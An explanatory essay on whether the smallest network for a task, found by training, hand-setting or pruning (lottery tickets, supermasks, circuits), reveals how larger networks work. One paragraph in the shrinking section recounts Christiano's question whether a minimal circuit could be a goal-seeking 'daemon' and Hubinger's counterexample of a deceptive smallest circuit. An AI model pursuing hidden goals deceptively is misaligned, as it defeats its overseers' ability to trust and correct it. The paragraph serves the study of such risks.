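# Searching for the smallest network that has a capability, as a way to understand larger ones

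## What counts as the smallest network for a task

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. People write the procedure that adjusts the weights, called training, but they don't write the weights themselves, so a trained network can add two numbers or finish a sentence without anyone knowing how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field.

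One way to study how networks perform a task is to find the smallest network that can do it and examine how it works. Some researchers train progressively narrower networks, some prune a trained network by removing weights or units, and some set every weight by hand. They hope the result shows how larger networks do the same task, but a very small network could depend on a trick that larger ones don't use. Whether it does is hard to discuss without first defining "smallest" and what it means for two networks to work "the same way", because both phrases have more than one meaning.

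### A transformer small enough to draw

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its internal vectors have only two numbers each, so one can plot every internal state as a point on paper. It reads sequences of tokens (separate symbols), each an integer from 0 to 10 or a plus sign. The token after a plus sign must be the most recent even number, so 8 must follow 5 3 8 7 +. Any token may follow a number.

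Take the input 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, for which the right answer is 6.

The network stores a two-number vector, or embedding, for each of the twelve tokens and each of the eight positions it can handle, and adds the token's vector to the position's. The number of entries in each vector is the network's width, here 2. Training placed the even numbers well apart near the top of the plane, bunched the odd numbers in the middle, and put the plus sign far from both. Bunching the odd numbers makes sense because an odd number is never the answer after a plus sign, so there is little need to tell 7 from 9. The position vectors run from bottom to top in steps shorter than the distances between the main groups, so position shifts each token slightly without moving it out of its group.

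The next component is an attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information from chosen earlier positions to the current one. It multiplies every point by three learned 2×2 matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. The score between the final plus sign and an earlier position is the dot product of the plus sign's query with that position's key, divided by √2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. In the trained network, even numbers score high, odd numbers score low, and later positions score higher than earlier ones. The 6 gets most of the weight because the 9 and the 5 after it are odd and both 4s come before it, so the head's output is close to the value vector for 6.

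The network then adds this output to the plus sign's existing vector. Researchers call this running sum of each part's contributions the residual stream. On the plane, an arrow represents the addition. All plus signs start in the lower half, where each even number has its own zone, and the arrow moves this one into the zone for 6.

What draws the zones is the rest of the network. A feed-forward layer takes the point and computes 32 hidden units from it. Each unit is a weighted sum that becomes zero if it would be negative, an operation with the name ReLU. The layer combines the units into two numbers and adds those to the stream, and a last linear map produces a score for each of the twelve tokens. The 6 wins. (A transformer layer usually means the attention and feed-forward parts together, so this network has one layer in that sense.)

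Training took 20,000 steps, or about 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. The error rate after plus signs started near 90%, stayed roughly flat for about 7,500 steps, and ended close to zero.

The network is minimal in width, depth and number of heads, but its feed-forward layer has 32 hidden units, sixteen times the embedding width. Mahajne and Moldwin list this setting among the hyperparameters and do not present it as the smallest that would work. Going by the shapes of the matrices, the layer holds roughly 160 of the network's about 250 parameters, so the network is not minimal by parameter count. The choice also affects what they explain. They read the attention path step by step, but they read the feed-forward layer from outside, through the map of zones it helps to produce, and they claim near-complete interpretability only for the embeddings and attention. They also studied a single training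 run, and they point out that it is unknown which parts of the layout a second run would reproduce.

### Three different minima

Even with an agreed way of counting, "the smallest network for this task" can refer to three things.

The smallest hand-set network is the smallest known network that performs the task with weights chosen by a person. The smallest trained network is the smallest known network that reaches a stated accuracy through training. The smallest sufficient subnetwork is the smallest set of parts of an existing network that still performs the task when the other parts are removed.

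For the same architecture and accuracy, the smallest possible network with hand-set weights can't be larger than the smallest trained one, because a person could always copy the trained weights by hand. It can easily be smaller, because training moves in small steps from a random start and may never reach some weights that would work. This difference in size is the discoverability gap, and it can be measured in tiny networks that add ten-digit numbers.

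Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, ran an experiment that shows how much depends on the route. Their task was a multiplexor: six binary inputs, two of which determine which of the other four the network should pass to its output. They trained networks with four hidden units from scratch, 100 times, and 17% of the runs got stuck and never reached the required accuracy. Then they trained networks with eight hidden units and trimmed them to four, one unit at a time, retraining after each cut. None of those runs failed. The finished networks have the same size in both cases. On a second task, which paired random inputs with random outputs, the failure rate was 17% for small networks trained directly and 8.3% for trimmed ones, though on one of the ten training sets trimming did worse. So a "smallest trained network" is always the smallest for some particular way of training, and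 a new method can lower the record without anything about the task having changed. (Later work on lottery tickets, subnetworks that match the full network when trained from their early weights, takes up the same point.)

The smallest sufficient subnetwork need not resemble either of the others. Ordinary training does little to make a large network compact, so the network may spread a computation over many parts or duplicate it. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised to find that they could often delete a hidden unit, without retraining, and keep performance above the required level. This redundancy makes pruning possible, but it also means that different ways of pruning can produce different sufficient subnetworks.

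### Three senses of "the same mechanism"

Suppose a minimal network and a large network perform the same task. Saying that they work the same way could mean that they give the same outputs, follow the same algorithm, or have the same parts in the same roles.

Cognitive scientists met this problem decades ago, when they asked whether a computer model of the mind works like the mind. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, return to Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm on the same basic operations. For neural networks, it helps to split this demanding standard, because two networks could follow the same procedure with quite different arrangements of heads and units.

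Testing whether two networks give the same outputs means running both on many inputs, including some not used in training, and comparing their mistakes as well as their successes. Agreement on one input is very weak evidence. As *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes, a subnetwork could compute a vastly different function from the full network and match it only on that input.

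Comparing two networks' outputs cannot establish that they use the same algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six different procedures for one task directly into transformer weights. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, …, 10. The other two count, relying on the fact that ten numbers drawn from ten possibilities must include a duplicate if any is missing. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each procedure with different architectures and weights, and all 600 networks scored at least 96%.

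Sun and Toneva compared internal vectors to tell the procedures apart. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. It then tests whether a network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, where "close" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. If that comparison can't separate the two networks, they count as congruent. The sorting procedures had an average congruence of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting procedures. They note that if a small model were equivalent to a large one in this sense, an analysis of the small model would also interpret the large one. Using minimal networks to understand larger ones depends on such an equivalence. But Sun and Toneva calibrated the method only on programs whose algorithms they had written themselves, and a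 score of 0.43 among procedures that all sort shows that "same algorithm" comes in degrees.

Ablation tests whether two networks use the same parts. It means replacing a part's activity with another value and seeing what changes. In the plus-sign transformer, one could replace the attention head's output with its average over many inputs. Every plus sign in a given position would then have the same representation whatever even number came before it, and the network could no longer follow the rule. This would show that the head matters in that network, but showing that a matching head in a larger network has the same role would require the corresponding experiment there.

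The result depends on what value replaces a removed part. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the usual options. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is simple but arbitrary, and can push a network into states that never occur in normal use. Mean ablation uses the part's average activity over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activity on some other input. The last two methods remove only the information that varies between inputs. If every test sentence is in English, whatever the part contributes to handling English stays in place.

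Ablation also gives a way to score a circuit, a set of network parts and connections that someone proposes as the explanation of one behaviour. One ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has a compact formula for the resulting score, which researchers call faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

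Here m is an average measure of performance, M is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the intact model scored 10, the fully ablated one 2 and the circuit 8, faithfulness would be 0.75. A circuit that performs as well as the intact model gets 1. The paper also checks for completeness, which means that ablating the circuit itself should do about as much damage as ablating everything. If it doesn't, the model has another route to the answer that the circuit leaves out.

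Faithfulness in the broader sense means reproducing the model's mistakes as well as its right answers. A circuit that solved the task better than the full model would be a poor description of the model. For this reason Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compare circuits with the model's own answers, including wrong ones, on most of their tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures size separately from faithfulness, sufficiency and necessity, as the fraction of connections that a circuit keeps. It also compares every circuit with 100 random ones of equal size, to check that a random selection would not have done as well.

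It is unclear how far these scores can be trusted. Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method, and that seemingly minor changes of method changed the scores a lot. They conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits in pretrained language models to see whether the one that better reproduced the model's answers on unseen prompts also had the higher faithfulness score. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In a separate experiment, they made the circuits by swapping some parts of a published circuit for parts outside it. On a task about comparing years, the worse circuit then scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when ablation used resampled signals and 53.4% when it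 used zeros. They attribute this to ablation changing the inputs to the remaining parts, which lets a circuit score higher by handling the replacement signals well. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. Their standard for "better" also relies on resampled signals, so the percentages probably measure how often two reasonable tests disagree more than how often the faithfulness score is wrong.

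This is a particular problem when searching for the smallest sufficient subnetwork. As a researcher removes more of the network, more of the input to the remaining parts is artificial, and the search increasingly favours parts that happen to work with such input.

### The case for shrinking, in 1988 and since

Mozer and Smolensky complained that when you open up a network, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They removed units until what was left resembled a rule. They argued that a simple network that is right in 95% of cases may be preferable, for understanding, to a complex one that is right in all of them.

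They defined the relevance of a unit as the error of the network without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly means a full pass through the training data for every unit. To avoid that, they imagined a dial aᵢ on the output of each unit, where 1 leaves the unit alone and 0 removes it, and estimated relevance from the slope of the error E at the normal setting:

relevance of unit i = E(aᵢ = 0) − E(aᵢ = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂aᵢ, taken at aᵢ = 1

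The computation ordinarily used in training gives that slope for all units at once. The procedure is to train the network, remove the least relevant unit, retrain, and repeat.

One of their examples has four binary inputs, A to D. The output should be on when A and B are both on, and also when all four inputs are off. A network with two hidden units used one for the rule and the other for the exception, with average relevances of 1.49 and 0.17 respectively. Removing the exception unit leaves a network that can be described in half a sentence and gets 15 of the 16 cases right.

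A small network trained on only one task is easier to study because it has fewer parts to read and no unrelated functions mixed in. In a language model, the same attention head may serve many functions, so an ablation can damage several at once, and the experimenter has to work out which mattered.

Another example from the same paper shows the main difficulty. A network had to sort pictures of trains into eastbound and westbound from seven features. Either of two pairs of features is enough: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. Trimming the inputs from seven to two left one of these pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have done so 9.5% of the time. Trimming therefore found a short, correct rule, but the original network was not following that rule. It used nearly all seven inputs, since six of them correlated with the answer to some degree.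 The short rule is also not unique, because the other pair would have worked equally well.

The idea that the smallest network has no room for anything extra also has a counterpart in AI safety. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (an arrangement of logic gates) for a problem could be a "daemon", an optimizer that has its own goals and solves the problem only because doing so serves them. Christiano's intuition was that it could not, because a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning about whether to cooperate. This is hard to prove, since the daemon's computations might be too tangled for any efficient method to extract that smaller circuit. Evan Hubinger replied in September 2019 with a conditional counterexample. If the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks works by searching for a good policy and running it, and the search finds a deceptive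 policy on one of the tasks, then the tasks can be combined into a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. Critics doubted that the smallest circuit would work by search, because building in the right policy directly might take a smaller circuit.

### What a narrow network has to do differently

The train example had too many inputs. A different objection to shrinking a network is that a narrow one has to pack things together, while a wide one may not.

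Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the packing in a deliberately simple network. A feature, roughly, is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a horizontal edge in an image. They squeezed n features x into a hidden vector of smaller width m and trained the network to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden vector. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on sparsity, meaning how often a feature is absent. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.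 Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

The reason is a trade-off. For the version without the ReLU, the training loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, and it grows whenever two directions are not perpendicular, because one feature then looks like a faint version of another. Without the ReLU, packing in extra features never pays. With it, interference that comes out negative is set to zero, and a slightly negative b can cancel small positive interference too. If features are sparse, they also seldom occur together. Packing then becomes worthwhile.

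*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that, in the same model, features can all have perpendicular directions only if there are no more of them than the width. Beyond that, some have to overlap. If each of the plus-sign transformer's twelve tokens counts as a feature, it is far past that limit, and its two dimensions also have to hold position. Some of what Mahajne and Moldwin found in their plots, such as the ladder of positions inside each token's patch, could therefore come from having only two dimensions and have nothing to do with the rule. A network of width 64 could keep position and token identity entirely separate.

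That is a serious objection, but it holds only if large networks are free of this pressure, and they don't seem to be. Elhage and colleagues note that single units in large language models rarely appear to correspond to clean features. They suggest that real networks are noisily simulating much larger and sparser ones. In their toy model, a network twice as wide filled the extra room by storing twice as many features.

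Small and large networks differ in which features overlap. A tiny network trained on one task has to overlap that task's features, which it needs at the same moment, when interference does the most harm. A language model can let a feature for last even numbers overlap with one for French verb endings, since the two rarely occur together, and keep the features of either task well apart. If language models do this, the large network could run the cleaner version of the algorithm, and the small network's version would have complications caused by the overlap. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models.

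## Lottery tickets: image classifiers pruned and retrained

Removing individual weights makes a network smaller without making it narrower. The units lose most of their connections, but they all remain, so the network doesn't have to fit its features into fewer dimensions. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) introduced the best-known procedure of this kind. Researchers could already remove 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but networks that were this sparse from the start learned badly. Frankle and Carbin wanted to know whether some of them could learn well.

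### Train, prune, reset, repeat

The procedure has four steps, and the last three repeat:

1. Give the network random starting weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, for example 20% of them. A mask m records the choice, with a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each weight that goes.
4. Set the remaining weights back to their saved starting values.

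Pruning 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the original weights after n rounds, or 16.8% after eight rounds and 10.7% after ten. Step 4 was new, since earlier methods kept the trained values of the surviving weights and trained them a little more.

The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns the output of step 4. The hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. In symbols, if training f(x; θ₀) gives accuracy a after j steps, then there is a mask m, which keeps far fewer weights than the network has, for which training f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) gives accuracy a′ ≥ a after j′ ≤ j steps. (The sign ⊙ means multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask.) Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket because its connections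 happened to draw good starting values.

Frankle and Carbin first pruned LeNet, a 266,000-weight network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With 3.6% left, its speed and accuracy had fallen back to the full network's. Then they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values. These networks fell below the full network's accuracy once 21.1% of the weights remained, whereas the tickets, with their original starting values, did so only at 2.9%. The arrangement of connections therefore could not explain the result by itself. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, pruning raised the accuracy of three small networks by up to 3.5 percentage points.

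Frankle and Carbin found that the tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did. This contradicts the simple explanation that the surviving weights had started close to their final values and needed little training.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" also offers an untested conjecture that ordinary training may work by finding a well-initialized subnetwork and training that, and that large networks learn easily because they contain so many candidates. If this is right, the ticket is the part of the large network that performs the task, so studying the ticket is studying the large network. The hypothesis itself is the much weaker claim that the subnetwork could have learned the task alone, which leaves open whether it would have learned it in the same way.

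### Why larger networks need a later reset

The procedure worked less well on larger networks. Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, when they trained it at its usual learning rate (the size of the training steps). They found some when they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The original procedure also failed on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues pruned ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, and reset it to its starting weights. It reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% they got by removing weights at random.

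*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes the remedy, called rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

Frankle and colleagues worked out when it is necessary. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the images in a different random order. Then they mixed the two sets of final weights, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, and measured the error of the mixture for values of α between 0 and 1. If the error never rose more than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two copies, they called the network stable, meaning that the order of the images no longer affected which region of weight space training reached. LeNet was stable from the start, while ResNet-50 became stable about 20% of the way through training. Heavily pruned networks matched the full network's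 accuracy only if they were stable too.

In large networks, a ticket depends on early training as well as on lucky initial weights. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, later managed to reset large networks all the way to their initial weights by using a more stable training method. But their other experiments suggested that tickets retrain to the same regions of weight space that the full network had reached. They concluded that nobody could have found the existing tickets without first training the full network, which undercuts the idea that a ticket is there to be found in the random weights before training.

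These findings have mostly held up in later work. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues, 2026) found that the hypothesis generally holds for networks whose weights are probability distributions, although the tickets get worse at very high sparsity. The search still takes a lot of computation because every round needs another training run, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes repeated magnitude pruning as the primary method. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) reports that the less computationally demanding methods, which score weights before training, lose accuracy and fail basic sanity checks. The paper's alternative searches for a subnetwork whose outputs stay close to the full network's, and it clearly beats rewinding only when very few weights remain.

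In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain that the field has no agreed experimental setting, which makes results hard to compare. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) calls the hypothesis influential but impractical, and quotes Frankle as no longer recommending lottery tickets as a research area. That criticism is mostly about practical use. A ticket that takes a lot of compute to find would still be fine for someone who wants to understand networks, if it showed how the original network works.

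### Dissecting a pruned ResNet-50

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning makes a network easier to understand. They considered three possibilities. Pruning might have no effect on interpretability until accuracy fell. It might help, because superfluous weights obscure a simpler function. Or it might hurt, because a network with few weights has to compress its concepts until no single unit represents a recognisable concept.

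They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, removed 20% of the weights per round, and rewound the rest to their values from early in training. (One sentence in the paper describes removing the weights with the "highest" magnitudes, which must be a slip, since the methods it cites remove the lowest.) They chose rewinding over light retraining to give the pruned network more freedom to learn something new.

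Their measure, network dissection, identifies units that detect a single concept. It uses images in which people have labelled the pixels that belong to concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it marks the pixels where the unit's activation is above a level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time. It then divides the number of pixels that are both marked and carry a given label by the number that are marked, labelled or both. A unit counts as interpretable if this ratio is above 0.05 for some concept. This is a low cutoff. For example, if a unit marks 1,000 pixels, 2,000 pixels show dogs, and 200 pixels are in both groups, the ratio is 200/2,800, or about 0.07, so the unit counts as a dog detector.

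Frankle and Bau dissected the 2,048 units of the last group of layers in three networks with different random starts. As long as at least 16.8% of the weights remained, accuracy matched the original, and pruning neither harmed nor improved interpretability, as measured by the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts. All three measures declined with further pruning. Objects and scenes disappeared more readily than simpler concepts.

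They also checked whether the same units still detected the same concepts. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the original network still were, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before. So roughly 56% of the original detectors (0.8 × 0.7) still detected the same concept.

It is hard to judge whether 56% is a lot, because there is no control. The pruned and original networks share their early weights, so we would expect some agreement anyway. Some units might also change their concept if the full network were retrained from the same early point without pruning, and that experiment would show how much of the turnover comes from pruning. Accuracy had already dropped by about a point at this level of pruning, so the figure describes a network slightly too small to count as a winning ticket.

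The result counts against Mozer and Smolensky's hope that trimming a network makes it easier to understand. But network dissection measures only what each unit responds to. A unit with a tenth of its former connections might be much easier to trace back to its inputs, even if the concept it detects is no clearer than before. Frankle and Bau did not measure this. They also pruned only individual weights, and they note that removing whole units could give quite different results.

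### Different concepts for the same bird

A pruned network can keep its concept detectors but use them differently. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, therefore asked which concepts a pruned network uses to recognise a class. They used photographs of 200 bird species and images of skin lesions, and removed 10% of the weights per round. After each round they trained one simple model to predict concepts such as "cone-shaped bill" from the network's internal vector, and another to predict the class from a weighted sum of the concepts. They took the concepts with the largest weights as the explanation.

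For the house sparrow, the full network's top three concepts were a grey breast, black upperparts and brown as the main colour. With 23% of the weights left, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. More worryingly, two of the full network's top three concepts for malignant skin lesions dropped out, including the blue-whitish veil, a recognised sign of malignancy. One of the replacements was a typical pigment network, which is clinically irrelevant to malignancy and had been the full network's top concept for benign lesions.

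The two experiments cover different ranges of pruning, so this result need not contradict Frankle and Bau. ResNet-50 kept its accuracy on ImageNet down to 16.8% of its weights. The bird classifier's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of its weights left, so it was not a winning ticket, and a network that gets about half the birds wrong can be expected to use worse evidence. Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that the change of concepts may have caused the drop in accuracy, but it seems just as possible that the drop caused the change.

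Some lists changed early, while the network still had 90% of its weights. For the house sparrow, the cone-shaped bill had already replaced the black upperparts. This is also weak evidence. The bird experiment had 108 concepts, many of which occur together in real birds, so a small shift in the weights can reorder the top three. Comparing two unpruned networks from separate training runs would show how stable such lists are without pruning.

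### What pruned networks forget

A pruned network can keep its overall accuracy and still give different answers from the unpruned network on some images. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared pruned and unpruned networks image by image. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, gradually removing each network's smallest weights during a single training run. They did not reset the remaining weights, so these networks were not lottery tickets. They counted an image as affected if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones.

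On ImageNet, removing half of ResNet-50's weights lowered accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.60%. The losses were uneven. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and pruning affected 5,136 images, about a tenth of the test set.

The counts at light pruning need some caution. Hooker and colleagues also tried rounding the weights to 16-bit numbers, which hardly changes a network, and accuracy stayed at 76.65%. By the same definition, this affected 2,019 images, more than the 1,819 affected by pruning 30% of the weights. Two groups of 30 separately trained networks would probably disagree on about 2,000 images even without pruning or rounding. That does not explain the excess at 70% pruning (3,073 images) and at 90%.

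Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images, half affected by pruning and half not, without telling them which were which. The participants judged that 43.55% of the affected images required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. Affected images also more often showed several objects (59.15% against 39.53%) or had a wrong or inadequate label (20.05% against 8.90%). They were hard for the unpruned network too, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly. Pruned networks were also less robust to noise and other image corruptions.

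Hooker and colleagues infer that large networks use much of their extra capacity for rare and atypical cases. If so, a pruned classifier is a reasonable guide to how the original handles an ordinary photograph of a crab, but a poor guide to how it tells a rock crab from a fiddler crab. Someone who studied only the pruned network could not tell what was missing. Mozer and Smolensky had openly accepted such losses to get a simpler network.

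### Masks on untrained networks

So far the worry has been that pruning removes things. It can also add them.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested which steps of the procedure mattered, using LeNet and three small CIFAR-10 networks. In step 4, they replaced the saved starting values with new ones. The tickets still trained well as long as every weight kept its original sign, even when all weights in a layer had the same magnitude. The idea persists in *Find A Winning Sign* (2025), subtitled "Sign Is All We Need to Win the Lottery".

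Freezing the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero made the networks perform worse. Zero was evidently a good value for these weights, because a weight that is small at the end of training has often been shrinking during training, and setting it to zero moves it further in the same direction. Removing weights is therefore a kind of training, and applying the mask to the starting weights gives them some of what the full network learned.

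This suggests applying the mask to the starting weights and not training them at all. An untrained network reads digits at chance level, about 10%. With a mask from a trained network, the same random weights got nearly 40% right. When Zhou and colleagues kept only large weights whose sign had not changed in training, and gave all the weights in a layer the same size, accuracy rose to 86%. They called such masks supermasks.

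They then trained the mask directly. Each weight got an adjustable probability of staying in the network, and gradient descent changed the probabilities while the weights stayed frozen at random values. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, brought this to ImageNet with a different method. They gave each weight a score s and used only the top-scoring weights in each layer, for example the top 30%. After each batch of images they updated every score, including those of unused weights:

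s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w

Here w is the connection's fixed weight, Z is the output of the unit the connection comes from, I is the total input to the unit it leads to, L is the error, and α is the learning rate. A connection's score rises when it would push the receiving unit's input in the direction that reduces the error.

The best results of both groups, with random signs and equal sizes for the weights in a layer, compare with ordinary training as follows:

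| Task and network | Random weights, mask from a trained network | Random weights, learned mask | Trained weights, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, Wide ResNet-50 | not tried | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The ImageNet subnetwork has 20.6 million weights, all random, and matches the performance of a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. A similar result holds for translation. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused one layer of random weights with different masks and added pretrained word embeddings. The resulting network reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers on two translation benchmarks.

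Ramanujan and colleagues explain why such subnetworks should exist. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork of a large random network is close enough to a smaller, well-trained network to perform as well. If the random network has S subnetworks, the chance that none of them is close enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. S grows very quickly with width, so this chance goes to zero. Keeping about half of the weights tends to work well for the same reason, because it allows the most possible subnetworks. There are 190 ways to choose 2 weights out of 20, and 184,756 ways to choose 10.

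The search left these weights at their random values but fitted the mask to labelled images. A choice of 20.6 million weights out of 69 million can hold about 60 million bits of information, which is plenty of room for what training would otherwise have stored in the weights. The capability is real, but the random network didn't contain it in any useful sense before the search, so it is somewhat misleading to say that the search "found" it.

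Pruning alone can also produce units that respond to recognisable concepts. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) pruned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 40% per round, reset the surviving weights to their random starting values each time, and examined the units before any retraining. The number of interpretable units rose from round to round, and the new ones mostly responded to simple things such as colours. Frankle and Bau had found no gain in interpretability from pruning, but they rewound to weights that had already had some training and dissected their networks after retraining, when a few colour detectors would hardly stand out.

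### How much of the original a ticket keeps

If someone prunes a classifier to a tenth of its weights, retrains it, and finds a neat mechanism inside, that mechanism could be the original network's, or it could have come from the choice of mask or the retraining.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, could tell these apart because they built networks whose features are directly readable. The task is to evaluate a logical formula of the form "these four inputs are all on, or those four are, or …". A unit that checks for one such group has a positive effective weight on each of its four inputs. Bebchuk and Shavit call this pattern a code, and units that supply evidence against the formula have a matching kind. They can look up which unit carries which code.

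In one representative run, the fully trained network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of its first-layer weights, at their trained values, cut accuracy to 72.5%. Applying the same mask to the untrained starting weights gave higher accuracy, 85.6%, and removing the other weights was enough to produce new codes. Retraining the masked network raised its accuracy to 96.3%, with a visibly different set of codes from the original network's.

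Bebchuk and Shavit measured the overlap in a second experiment. They kept half of the first-layer weights, chosen by estimated importance in the trained network, then reset and retrained the network. The resulting ticket reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for the full network, and had 53% of the full network's codes in the same units. A random mask of the same size gave 73.6% accuracy and 20% of the codes. A code missing from its original unit often appeared in another, so the overlap is higher if codes are counted regardless of unit.

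These are toy networks, and Bebchuk and Shavit compare their result to curing cancer in mice. Their 53% is close to the 56% of concept detectors that survived in ResNet-50, but the two measures are so different that the match may mean little. In both cases, the ticket is related to the original but is not a smaller copy of it. In the previous section's terms, there is some evidence that the ticket and the original have similar parts, but much less that they follow the same algorithm, which none of the ImageNet studies tested.

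A network may also contain more than one winning ticket. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis (2026)* reports that in pretrained language models, a random subset of the parameters, if large enough, is sufficient for further training by reinforcement learning. Such training is easier than learning from scratch, and on image tasks random subsets do worse than pruned ones. But where many subsets work, finding one that works is little reason to think the full network depends on it.

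A retrained ticket is thus mainly evidence about what a small network can learn from given starting weights. To learn about the original network, one should leave the surviving weights at their trained values and still check the mask. Masks that kept large weights got networks with random weights to nearly 40% accuracy on MNIST, while masks fitted to the task by gradient descent got them to 98%. The more a search optimises the mask for the task, the more of the capability may have come from the search.

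A suitable control is to run the same search, keeping the same number of weights, on a network of the same shape with random weights. If the search finds an equally good subnetwork there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced. Searches for circuits in language models also need this control, particularly when they learn the mask.

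## Modular addition: how width changes the algorithm

It is hard to tell whether a pruned image classifier follows the same algorithm as the original, because nobody knows what algorithm either one follows. Adding two numbers modulo p is a much simpler task, and researchers have written down formulas for what trained networks compute when they do it. They can vary the networks' width and see whether the formula changes.

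To add modulo p, one adds two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The network receives each number as a single token with its own embedding, so there are no digits to carry. It scores each of the p possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. With p = 59 there are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions, so an experimenter can check the network's answer to every one.

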